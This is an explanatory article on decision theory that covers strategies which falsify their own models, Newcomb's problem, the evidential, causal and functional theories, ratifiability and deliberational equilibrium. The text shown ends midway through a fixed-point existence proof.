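# Rational strategies that rely on a model of the world which the strategy itself could make false

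## What it means for a strategy to make its own model false

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person but possibly a firm, state or computer program, should choose when it does not know everything about its situation. On the standard account, the agent has a model of the world that includes probabilities, and it picks whatever does best on average according to that model. This works as long as the model stays accurate whatever the agent picks, but sometimes the agent's strategy makes the model false. Suppose a striker notices that a goalkeeper mostly dives right and decides to shoot left every time. If the goalkeeper studies recordings of the striker's penalties, he will start diving left. The striker's strategy made sense given his belief about the goalkeeper, but following it made that belief false.

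Decision theorists usually call an agent rational if it maximises expected utility given its beliefs. That definition is hard to apply to an agent like the striker.

### Models, strategies and best responses

Most of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) defines a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed, and the true state as the one that obtains. The agent does not know which state is true, so it spreads probability over several. Its *model* is that probability distribution together with its beliefs about how the world responds to its actions.

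A *strategy* is a full rule for what the agent does in each situation it may meet, and the rule may involve chance ("toss a coin, and on heads go left"). In one of Savage's examples, a man is finishing an omelet and has five good eggs in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The plan "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" specifies what he does if the egg is bad, which "break it into the bowl" leaves open. Savage treats choosing a plan like this as a single decision, although he concedes that nobody could plan a life, or even a picnic, this way.

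*Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To get the *expected utility* of a strategy $\sigma$, multiply the utility of what it leads to in each state $s$ by the probability $P(s)$ of that state, and add up:

$$EU(\sigma) = \sum_s P(s)\, u(\sigma, s)$$

A strategy is a *best response* to a model if no other strategy has a higher expected utility under that model. Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, has much the same concept, called an optimal policy. For an environment whose workings the agent knows, as in blackjack, *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* defines the optimal policy as one that no other policy beats in expected reward. The environment in that paper receives the agent's moves and returns observations, but it has no access to the policy that produced the moves.

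### Guessing a bit

Suppose an agent has to guess a bit, 0 or 1, and receives 1 if it guesses right and 0 if it guesses wrong. Its model gives bit 0 a probability of 0.6. If it guesses 0 with probability $q$, its expected payoff under the model is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, or $0.4 + 0.2q$. This increases with $q$, so the best response is to always guess 0, for an expected payoff of 0.6. Tossing a fair coin would yield only 0.5. Randomizing doesn't help because, as *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out, expected utility is linear in the strategy's probabilities, so some deterministic strategy is always among the best.

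The world can also contain a *predictor*, a part that acts on a forecast of the agent's strategy. Here, the predictor reads the strategy before play and sets the bit to whichever value the agent is less likely to guess. If the strategy is "always guess 0", the predictor sets the bit to 1 and the agent scores 0.

A single 1 would not refute the model, since a probability of 0.6 for bit 0 leaves a probability of 0.4 for a 1. But a probabilistic model is true if its probabilities match those with which the world produces the outcomes. Once the agent has settled on always guessing 0, the real probability of bit 0 is zero, so the model is false and the payoff will be 0 however often they play.

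An agent that learns from the loss would naturally adopt the model "the bit is 1". Its best response is then to always guess 1. The predictor reads this strategy and sets the bit to 0, so the new model is also false and the agent again gets a payoff of 0.

Mathematicians would describe this as a missing *fixed point*, an input that a function maps to itself. Squaring, for example, has the fixed points 0 and 1, while adding one has none. Here the function takes the bit that the agent is sure of and returns the bit that the predictor will set once the agent acts on that certainty. It sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, so the agent's certainty always turns out to be false. Any uneven probability also leads the agent to a definite guess, which the predictor then defeats. That leaves a probability of exactly one half, where every strategy is a best response and whether the belief comes out true depends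 on how the agent and the predictor each break the tie.

The agent could have guessed by tossing a fair coin. If the predictor can read the strategy but cannot foresee the toss, this earns 0.5 on average, and no strategy earns more. Under the agent's own model, however, tossing a coin was worse than always guessing 0, which would earn 0.6 on average. An agent that trusts a fixed model of the bit has no reason to give up expected reward to be unpredictable, because in that model the bit does not depend on whether the agent can be predicted.

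### Savage's independence assumption

Savage discusses a wager that looks almost the same. A man has taken two unbroken eggs from his icebox, one brown and one white. Savage offers him a dollar if he names one as good and is right. If the man names the brown egg, Savage concludes that he thinks it more likely to be good than the white one. The wager is harmless because the eggs are already good or bad, and the man's choice doesn't change that. If the experimenter switched eggs in anticipation of the guess, the wager would stop working, even as a way to find out what the man believes, because he might name an egg to try to outwit the experimenter.

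This independence is part of how Savage defines an act, as a function that attaches a consequence to each state. The states are given in advance, and the choice of act determines only what follows in each of them. Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* explains that Savage's theory needs the acts and states in a decision problem to be independent of each other. The formula above makes the same assumption, since $P(s)$ contains no $\sigma$. The forum essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that an agent in Savage's framework also gives no probability to its own acts, because "I choose this act" is never a proposition about the state of the world. So if the states are just "the bit is 0" and "the bit is 1", the agent cannot express the belief that the bit depends on its strategy.

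Much ordinary reasoning relies on the same assumption. Savage's businessman is considering buying a property and wonders who will win the next presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he buys. This reasoning works as long as his purchase doesn't change who wins. Titelbaum borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Weirich in which a student reasons the same way about an exam. In Titelbaum's numbers, passing is worth 18 to a student who studied and 20 to one who didn't, and failing is worth −5 and −3. Not studying is better by 2 whether he passes or fails, so he doesn't study.

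Titelbaum calls this "clearly a horrible argument", since studying affects whether the student passes. It is also an example of a strategy that makes its own model false. Suppose the student puts his chance of passing at 0.9 because he has always studied and always passed (the probabilities here are only for illustration). If he applies that figure whether or not he studies, not studying has an expected utility of 17.7 and studying has 15.7. But if his chance of passing without studying is really 0.2, the expected utility of not studying is 1.6. His estimate of 0.9 is correct only if he studies, and relying on it leads him not to.

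One can often restore independence by describing the states differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) considers a smoker deciding whether to quit. Her lifespan depends on her choice, so it cannot serve as the state; Savage would instead use her body's propensity to react to smoking, which does not depend on it. The same approach works for the bit if the states are the predictor's possible rules ("it reverses my most likely guess", "it ignores me") and the acts are whole strategies. But the agent must then know which features of the world are independent of its choice before it can set up the problem. The encyclopedia raises this as an objection to Savage, who had hoped to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences, not assume them beforehand. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead dropped the independence requirement and replaced $P(s)$ with the probability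 of the state given the act, which immediately gives the right answer for the student.

### Two things that "could" can mean

The claim that a strategy relies on a model which the strategy could make false is ambiguous. It may mean that the model *is* false if the agent does what the model recommends. Such a model is *self-falsifying*. The student's 0.9 is one example, and the 0.6 for bit 0 is another when the predictor reverses the agent's guess.

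The phrase may also mean that the model is true if the agent acts on it but would have been false had the agent done something else. Suppose the predictor is a copying one instead of a hostile one, and sets the bit to whichever value the agent is more likely to guess. An agent whose model is "the bit is 0" always guesses 0, so the predictor sets the bit to 0 and the model is true. Had the agent always guessed 1, the bit would have been 1. This model is *self-confirming*, and the model and the strategy form a *coherent pair*, meaning that the strategy is a best response to the model and the model is true when the agent adopts the strategy. "The bit is 1" and "always guess 1" form another coherent pair in the same world.

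The objection to a self-falsifying model is that the agent acts on a claim that its own actions make false. This objection doesn't apply to a self-confirming model, because everything the agent relied on was true. The only possible objection left is that the model would have been false under a strategy the agent never adopted, and whether this counts as an objection depends on what the agent missed by not adopting that strategy.

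### Three standards for a choice

Suppose we keep the copying predictor, but a correct guess of 1 now pays 10, while a correct guess of 0 still pays 1. An agent convinced that the bit is 0 expects to earn 1 by guessing 0 and nothing by guessing 1, so it guesses 0 and is right. It earns 1, but it would have earned 10 by guessing 1.

We might ask at least three things of an agent. It should maximise expected utility given its model; its model should be true when the agent acts on it; and it should do well, meaning it gets as much as any strategy would actually have got in that world. In each case below, the agent plays a best response to its model.

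| Predictor and prizes | Model | Best response | Model true when acted on? | Actual payoff | Best payoff available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the guess, 1 for either bit | Bit 0 has probability 0.6 | Always guess 0 | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copies the guess, 1 for either bit | Bit 0 has probability 0.6 | Always guess 0 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the guess, 1 for either bit | The bit is 0 | Always guess 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
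| Copies the guess, 1 for bit 0 and 10 for bit 1 | The bit is 0 | Always guess 0 | Yes | 1 | 10 |

A true model is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well. With the copying predictor and equal prizes, the agent got the maximum payoff even though it gave the bit only a 0.6 probability of being 0, when it was certain to be 0. The agent that passed up the 10 was right about the bit but got less than it could have.

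The usual definition of rationality requires only that an agent maximise expected utility given its model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside what it is reasonable to believe or to want. Savage likewise says that he would use his postulates mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". By that measure, the agent that loses to the reversing predictor, revises its model, and loses again is rational throughout. If it had evidence of the predictor, it surely ought to have believed in it, but that is a requirement on its beliefs, additional to the requirement that it maximise.

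### How a strategy can affect its model's truth

The student's case involves plain cause and effect: what the agent does changes the state on which its payoff depends.

A forecast of the strategy can also make the model false, even before the agent acts. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a prediction of the agent's choice determines what is in a box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) lists markets, users and institutions among the things that may respond to expectations about an agent. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study environments that simulate the agent and react to what it would have done.

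Sometimes an agent's credences (degrees of belief) affect the outcome without any predictor, as when a speaker stumbles because she is sure she will.

An agent may also receive information about its own success and then drop the plan that the information was about. Dennis (2023) gives one example in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, the warning "you are unlikely to make money on the stock market".

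Idealised agents such as AIXI act on their world from outside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that when an agent is instead part of the world it models, its choice is a fact about that world, so a complete model would already contain a claim about what the agent will do.

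## Scoring a strategy by a fixed model or by the model its adoption would make true

One way to stop a strategy from falsifying its model is to write the dependence into the model. Instead of a single probability distribution over states, the agent has one distribution for each strategy it might adopt. This is a *policy-dependent model*. If $P_\sigma(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ would have if the agent adopted $\sigma$, there are now two ways to pick a strategy:

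$$\text{Fixed model:}\quad \sigma^* = \arg\max_\sigma \sum_s P(s)\,u(\sigma,s)$$

$$\text{Policy-dependent model:}\quad \sigma^* = \arg\max_\sigma \sum_s P_\sigma(s)\,u(\sigma,s)$$

The $\arg\max$ is the strategy with the largest sum. The formulas differ only in the subscript on $P$. The first scores every strategy by the same model of the world, while the second scores each strategy by the model that would be true if the agent adopted it.

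The second formula does well in the bit-guessing games. It selects the coin toss with the reversing predictor, which was not the best choice under the fixed model, and it selects guessing 1 with the copying predictor that gives a reward of 10 for a correct 1.

### Newcomb's problem

Many philosophers deny that an agent should use the second formula whenever someone predicts its strategy. Their reason is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969 (*Causal Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Nozick described it again in a 1974 magazine column, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A clear box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would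 take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Nozick's predictor is almost always right, but we will assume for now that it is perfect.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |
| Take only the opaque box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |

Suppose the agent's fixed model is "the box is full". Taking both boxes is the best response and promises \$1,001,000. But a perfect predictor foresaw this and left the box empty, so the model is false and the agent gets \$1,000. If the model is instead "the box is empty", the best response is again to take both, and this time the agent gets exactly the \$1,000 it expected. That model and that strategy form a coherent pair. (Taking both is also ratifiable, meaning that it is still best once the agent takes for granted that it will do so.)

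For any probability $p$ that the box is full, taking it alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$. Taking both is better by \$1,000 whatever the box contains. Nozick calls this the dominance argument.

Under the policy-dependent model, $P_{\text{one}}(\text{full}) = 1$ and $P_{\text{both}}(\text{full}) = 0$, so taking one box is the better strategy, worth \$1,000,000 against \$1,000 for taking both. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because in Nozick's version the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose at random. Randomizing by taking both boxes with probability $q$ is then worth only $1{,}000q$ dollars.

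The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good for one box to be the better choice. If it is right with probability $a$ whichever way the agent chooses, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000a$ and both are worth $1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000(1-a)$. One box is therefore better when $a$ exceeds 0.5005, as many of the column's readers worked out. Of the first 148 who wrote in, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Professional philosophers slightly favor taking both. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

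### The evidential and causal answers

Jeffrey's proposal to use the probability of the state given the act now goes by the name *evidential decision theory*:

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

Taking one box is excellent evidence that the box is full, so $V$ favours taking one box. Nozick considered a compromise: an agent may use the dominance argument only if the states are probabilistically independent of its acts, and must otherwise use Jeffrey's formula. He rejected it because of the following case.

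A man knows that his father was either S, who died in his thirties of an inherited disease, or T, who did not carry the gene for it. The gene also makes people more inclined to be scholarly. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer graduate school whether or not he is going to die young. For illustration, suppose that the academic life is worth 10 more to him than baseball, that dying young is worth −100, and that his chance of having the gene is 0.9 if he chooses graduate school and 0.1 if he chooses baseball. Jeffrey's formula then gives a $V$ of $10 - 90 = -80$ for graduate school and $-10$ for baseball. It ranks baseball higher, although his choice cannot change who his father was. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild".

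An evidential theorist can object to the numbers. The man's liking for the academic life is presumably evidence of the gene, and once he has taken it into account, his final choice may add little further evidence. If so, the two conditional probabilities are nearly equal and $V$ also favours graduate school. But this defence works only if the gene has an effect he can notice before he chooses, and it is easy to stipulate a gene that has no such effect.

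*Causal decision theory* avoids the problem by using what the act would bring about. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave the version that became standard. As Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, explains, they replace the probability of an outcome given the act with the probability that a conditional is true, "if I were to do $A$, then $S$ would obtain", written $A \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S$:

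$$U(A) = \sum_i P(A \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S_i)\,D(S_i)$$

$D(S_i)$ is the desirability of outcome $S_i$. The student deciding whether to study would be more likely to pass if he studied, so studying has the higher $U$. In Newcomb's problem the opaque box is already full or empty and would have the same contents whichever act the agent performed. The probability that it is full is therefore the same for both acts, and taking both boxes has the higher $U$. Causal decision theory thus lets the model vary only with the effects of the act, and the prediction in Newcomb's problem is not one of them.

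Evidential and causal theorists can both claim to respect Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces their disagreement to the kind of independence required, since probabilistic independence leads to the evidential theory and causal independence to the causal one. Nozick's column shows that this difference can change which act is recommended. If the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", their probabilities need not vary with the act. An agent sure that the prediction is right then compares \$1,000,000 with \$1,000, and even the fixed-model formula recommends taking one box. A causal theorist rejects these states because, given what is already in the box, the agent's choice determines whether the prediction is right.

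### Choosing the whole strategy

A third group of theories evaluates the agent's strategy, or the procedure that generates it, instead of the single act. The philosopher David Gauthier held such a view about dispositions. As Parfit (2001) summarises it, a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for the agent, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. Parfit asks how an act can be rational in self-interested terms if the agent knows it is worse for him.

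Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* applies a similar idea to complete strategies. He proposed it in a forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) cites. The agent considers every rule that maps possible observations to actions, evaluates each by the probabilities it had before observing anything, and follows the best rule even after it has made its observations.

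Updateless decision theory differs from evidential theory when the agent can see the money. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in one only if it foresees that the agent, on seeing it there, would leave the \$1,000 in the other. An agent that sees the million is certain it is there, so evidential and causal theorists alike would take both boxes, since \$1,001,000 is more than \$1,000,000. But a perfect predictor never shows such agents the million, so they get only \$1,000. An updateless agent compares the rules beforehand. "If the million is there, take only that box" is worth \$1,000,000, and "take both regardless" is worth \$1,000, so the agent follows the first rule even when it can see the million.

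Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, instead treat the decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent should ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If the predictor works by computing the same function, a different output would mean a different prediction as well as a different act, so the function should return "one box". The gene in Nozick's example doesn't depend on what the function returns, so the man can go to graduate school. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow their theory do better than those who follow causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, and better than those who follow evidential decision theory in a similar case about smoking. They claim it also does better than both in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he foresees that the traveller will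 pay him once they reach town.

### Does the predictor just reward irrationality?

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answers for causal theorists that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". A one-boxer who finds the million could have had \$1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and a two-boxer who finds the box empty would have had nothing by taking only that box.

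One response is that comparing people's winnings is fair if they faced the same choice. In the dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, a character named Erica argues that this requires the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. If one person can see that her box is empty and another can see the million in his, they face different choices, and his wealth doesn't show that she chose badly. But if the box is opaque, the one-boxer and the two-boxer have the same evidence. Erica would then compare their average winnings over many plays, so that one two-boxer's luck doesn't determine the result. The causal theorist can reply that the same evidence doesn't give them equal opportunities, since the one-boxers on average had more money in front of them.

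According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, someone who has decided to take both boxes expects \$1,000, so he cannot be aiming at the million. He can only be aiming to get more than he would have got by taking one box, and the paper denies that this aim is intelligible. A causal theorist would reply that everyone has this aim in ordinary choices, where nobody notices it because it coincides with getting the most money.

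Another reply is that the predictor doesn't reward irrationality, because it pays anyone who takes one box, whatever their reasons. This shows that the payment doesn't depend on bad reasoning, but Gibbard and Harper need only the weaker claim that the predictor pays for an act that is irrational on their theory.

Lewis thinks the argument ends in a standoff. He had hoped that both sides could accept the moral about irrationality, whatever rationality turned out to be. They can't, because no predictor can openly reward a choice that is irrational under Jeffrey's theory. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave the million for whoever makes the choice with the lower $V$. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is strong evidence of a million, which gives it the higher $V$. The same reasoning applies if that choice is taking both. If the two are tied, the predictor never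 leaves the million, so taking both has a $V$ that is \$1,000 higher and they aren't tied. As with the reversing predictor, every case is contradictory because a function has no fixed point. Here the function goes from the choice that is irrational to the choice that the announcement makes irrational.

The contradiction would disappear if the agent were certain to take both boxes, because the probability of a million given one box would then be undefined. But Lewis argues that an agent who is still deliberating isn't yet certain what it will do.

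Causal and policy-level theorists disagree less about what to do before the prediction. Several of Nozick's correspondents said that if the predictor had not yet made its forecast, they would try to become one-boxers. A causal theorist can agree, because the decision would then cause the forecast. The two camps still disagree about whether someone who first hears of the problem after the predictor has filled the box should act as though that earlier decision were still open.

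### Hoang's two systems

Lewis's deliberating agent has probabilities for its own choice. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, splits the agent into an epistemic system, Emma, which holds those probabilities, and a decision system, Dan, which chooses. Emma prefers a decision $X$ if her expected reward given $X$ is at least as high as given any alternative. She must give every option a positive probability, or some of these conditional expectations would be undefined.

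Hoang then describes a problem in which Emma is bound to expect Dan to choose badly. Dan must pick one of $n$ opaque boxes. A predictor, Omega, knows Emma's probabilities for Dan's choice and puts a reward of 1 in the first box to which she gives a probability of at most $1/n$. Such a box always exists because the probabilities add up to 1. Emma knows the rule, so she knows where the reward is, but she gives Dan at most a $1/n$ chance of picking that box. With ten boxes, she is at least 90% confident that he will make what she considers a bad decision. No way of designing Dan avoids this. Hoang concludes that choosing what Emma prefers is a property that a decision may or may not have, and that it cannot be a decision algorithm.

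The theorem limits what Emma can expect, which is different from what Dan can win. Suppose there are two boxes, and Emma thinks Dan will take each with probability one half. Omega puts the reward in the first box. If Dan always takes the first box, he wins every time, and Emma is wrong about him. If she learns this and raises her probability that he will take the first box, Omega moves the reward to the second.

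The theorem also doesn't show that policy-dependent scoring fails. Suppose Emma knows the probability with which Dan picks each box. Dan then wins with probability at most $1/n$, which he can reach by rolling a fair $n$-sided die. Rolling the die is therefore a best strategy by the second formula, even though it usually picks a box that Emma knows to be empty. No strategy can meet the demand that each single choice be best given probabilities that the choice doesn't change.

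Hoang notes that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because in AIXI's framework the reward for an act cannot depend on how probable the agent thought the act was.

His second theorem concerns Newcomb's problem with a less than perfect Omega. Omega estimates the probability $\omega$ that Dan will take one box and fills the opaque box with that probability. Emma believes that Omega started from the same prior probabilities as she did and has all her data and possibly more. Let $p$ be her own probability that Dan takes one box, and $\sigma^2$ (here a variance, not a strategy) her uncertainty about what Omega's estimate will be. Then

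$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{one}) = p + \frac{\sigma^2}{p}, \qquad P(\text{full} \mid \text{both}) = p - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-p}$$

The difference between the two is $\sigma^2/(p(1-p))$. If the clear box holds $r$ and the opaque one may hold $R$, Emma prefers one box exactly when

$$\frac{r}{R} \le \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}$$

If Omega knows nothing that Emma doesn't, $\sigma^2$ is zero and she prefers both boxes. If Omega is nearly omniscient, the right-hand side is close to 1 and she prefers one box. With the usual prizes, Omega needs only a small advantage in knowledge for her to prefer one box. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and Emma thinks Omega's estimate is equally likely to be 0.48 or 0.52. The probability of a full box is then 0.0016 higher given that Dan takes one box than given that he takes both. That difference is worth \$1,600, which is more than the \$1,000 he gives up.

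This explains why people who picture the predictor differently may disagree about which boxes to take. But Emma still uses conditional probabilities, as Jeffrey does, so the theorem won't persuade anyone who rejects Jeffrey's formula because of the inherited disease example.

### Where the policy-dependent model comes from

The second formula takes the map from strategies to worlds as given, but Newcomb's story doesn't fully specify that map. Stipulating a perfect predictor guarantees that predictions match choices, but leaves open what the box would have contained had the agent chosen differently. Theories differ on how to fill this gap, and each can be written as the second formula with its own $P_\sigma$. The table's last column is for an agent who already sees the million.

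| Theory | What varies between the options | Opaque box | Inherited disease | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Whatever the choice is evidence about | One box | Baseball | Both boxes |
| Causal | Whatever the choice affects | Both boxes | Graduate school | Both boxes |
| Functional | Whatever depends on the output of the agent's decision function | One box | Graduate school | One box |

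So telling an agent to use a policy-dependent model doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. One of the column's readers wrote that the problem is equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly. If so, taking only one box is clearly right, but Nozick replies that anyone who claims the two are equivalent must also explain why Newcomb's problem seems harder.

The functional theory's map is hard to specify because it must settle when a predictor depends on the agent's function. Hoang mentions a philosopher who has posed the problem to generations of students and has become good at guessing their answers. Suppose she guesses from each student's subject and is right 80% of the time. Her guess doesn't involve computing what the student will decide, so on a strict reading the functional theory recommends taking both boxes. If she reached the same accuracy by simulating each student's reasoning,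 it would recommend taking one. Most real predictors probably fall in between, and it isn't clear how closely their methods must resemble the agent's reasoning. Learning the map from experience is also hard, because an agent that always takes one box never sees what happens to agents like it that take both. Infra-Bayesian methods approach such uncertainty by working with a set of probability distributions instead of one.

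### When the predictor rewards a procedure

Everything so far assumes the world responds to what the agent would do. Suppose a predictor instead looks at how the agent decides. It puts the million in the opaque box for agents that use a fixed model and leaves the box empty for agents that use a policy-dependent one, whatever they choose. Both kinds of agent can see that taking only one box gains them nothing, so they all take two. The fixed-model agents get \$1,001,000 and the policy-dependent agents get \$1,000. The same strategy is paired with two different worlds, so no map from strategies to worlds can describe the situation.

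Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* imagines a demon that scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. Being irrational would then be beneficial, but Chappell denies that this would make it rational, so he argues against inferring what is rational from what is beneficial. A commenter on the piece replies that updateless and similar theories are meant for worlds that respond to what an agent would do and not to why. That restriction is reasonable and still covers the standard Newcomb's problem, but it gives up the general claim that the rational agent is whichever one ends up richest.

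Alternatively, the formula can score decision procedures instead of strategies. An agent facing the predictor above would then find that fixed-model reasoning scores best. Lewis's proof also carries over. If a predictor announced a million for every procedure that fails to score best, the announcement would make those procedures score best (unless all procedures scored the same to begin with). If a theory counts every reward in the score, the procedure it recommends will therefore always make agents richest, so their wealth is weaker evidence that it is the right theory of rational choice. In practice, the agent also needs some procedure to work out which procedure scores best, and the predictor may already have filled the box on the basis of that one.

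## Choices that stay best once predicted, and predictors that work against the agent

Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice must be *ratifiable*, meaning that an agent that has decided on it has no reason to change its mind. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable. Taking only the opaque box is not, because an agent that has decided to do so expects that box to be full and could get \$1,000 more by taking the other box too.

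Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, writes the test as an inequality. Let $\delta_A$ be the decision to do $A$, and let $U(B \mid \delta_A)$ be the expected utility of doing $B$ according to the credences the agent has after deciding on $A$. Then $A$ is ratifiable if, for every alternative $B$,

$$U(A \mid \delta_A) \ge U(B \mid \delta_A)$$

Both sides of the comparison use the same model, the one that goes with a decision to do $A$. If that model is accurate, it forms a coherent pair with $A$. Scoring by a policy-dependent model instead compares $U(A \mid \delta_A)$ with $U(B \mid \delta_B)$, so each option is evaluated under the model that goes with choosing it.

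Jeffrey wanted evidential decision theory to recommend taking both boxes. The agent's decision is evidence about the prediction, but once the agent knows what it has decided, the act of taking one box or two gives it little further evidence. Taking both is then better by \$1,000, even under Jeffrey's formula. Jeffrey later came to see problems with this argument. Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, finds his worries unconvincing, but also argues that ratificationist arguments are valid only if they tacitly assume causal decision theory.

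### Death in Damascus

Sometimes no option stays best once predicted. Gibbard and Harper illustrate this with an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, but the appointment was always in Aleppo, and Death finds him there. Death works from a book compiled weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions.

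Suppose the man knows about the book. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the man's reasoning. If he thinks the book says Damascus, Aleppo is the better choice. But as he becomes confident that he will go to Aleppo, he also becomes confident that the book says Aleppo, which makes Damascus better, and so on.

To put numbers on this, let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the journey to Aleppo cost 0.1.

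| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Neither choice is ratifiable, because whichever one the man is sure he will make, the other is worth more. If he is sure he will stay, he expects Death in Damascus, so staying is worth 0 and going is worth 0.9. If he is sure he will go, going is worth −0.1 and staying is worth 1.

Suppose the man now uses a chance device that sends him to Aleppo with probability $q$. Death foresees $q$ but not the result, and goes to Aleppo with the same probability by a separate draw. Staying is worth $q$, because the man survives if Death is in Aleppo. Going is worth $(1-q) - 0.1 = 0.9 - q$. The two are equal at $q = 0.45$, where each is worth 0.45. The man then gains nothing by changing his mind, so "go with probability 0.45" is ratifiable. In the original story, which has no travel cost,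 the corresponding mixture is 50-50, which William Harper recommended in 1986.

### Deliberating until the credences settle

The man can also arrive at 0.45 by thinking, without any chance device. Joyce sets out a model of this process that the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed. The agent has a credence for each of its own acts, which estimates how likely it is to end up doing that act. It calculates the expected utility of every act from its current beliefs about the world. It then raises its credence in acts that are better than the average of these utilities, weighted by its credences in the acts, and lowers its credence in acts that are worse. Finally, it adjusts its beliefs about the world to match and starts again. One rule that does this is

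$$p_{t+1}(A) = p_t(A)\,\frac{U_t(A)}{\sum_B p_t(B)\,U_t(B)}$$

where the utility scale puts the worst outcome at zero.

In the man's case, the worst outcome is dying in Aleppo, so we add 0.1 to everything. If his credence that Death will be in Aleppo always equals his credence $q$ that he will go there himself, staying is worth $q + 0.1$ and going is worth $1 - q$. The rule then simplifies to

$$q_{t+1} = \frac{q_t}{2q_t + 0.1}$$

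If his credence that he will go starts at 0.9, it moves to 0.474, then 0.452, then 0.450. If it starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.333, 0.435 and 0.448, and approaches the same value. If he instead became certain at each step that he would do whatever currently looked better, his choice would alternate between the two cities forever.

Under the *deliberational decision theory* in Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007), an agent is rational if its credences in its own acts are in equilibrium at the end of deliberation, so that its own rules require no further change. Arntzenius's motive is that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision. You would take advice from a friend who had the same aims as you and more information, and your future self is in that friend's position.

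His example, from the philosopher Andy Egan, involves no predictor. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He values a world without them at 10, his own death at −100, and not pressing at 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance he is a psychopath, so pressing looks worth $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 100 = 8.9$. But he also thinks that if he presses, there is a 90% chance he is one. Once he is sure he will press, pressing is worth −89. If he is sure he won't, he is also sure he isn't a psychopath, and pressing looks worth 10.

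Johnny is indifferent when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which happens when his credence that he will press is 10/99, or about 10%. (Arntzenius gives slightly different figures, 9/110 and 10/110, but at those credences pressing is still worth 1, so Johnny would not yet have settled.)

Arntzenius takes a mixed decision to be a set of credences like this. Johnny is 10% confident that he will press the button; he hasn't resolved to roll a ten-sided die. Arntzenius admits that this view is odd, since decision theory then becomes a way to evaluate credences about acts and is no longer a guide to which act to perform. He prefers it because people seldom have a chance device they can set as they like, and giving them one would change the decision they face.

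### Why a coherent pair exists

Whenever an agent can mix its acts and the world responds continuously to the mixture, at least one coherent pair exists. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

Suppose the agent has finitely many acts, so that a strategy $\sigma$ is a list of their probabilities. Let $BR(\sigma)$ be the set of best responses to the policy-dependent model $P_\sigma$. We are looking for a strategy that belongs to its own set, because it would be a best response to the very model that its adoption makes true. The argument has four steps:

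1. The strategies form a space without holes or missing edges, and any blend of two strategies is also a strategy. With two acts, this space is the line from 0 to 1.
2. $BR(\sigma)$ is never empty, because one of finitely many acts must have the highest expected utility (or several tie for it).
3. $BR(\sigma)$ has no gaps. If two strategies are both best responses, so is any blend of them, because expected utility is linear in a strategy's probabilities.
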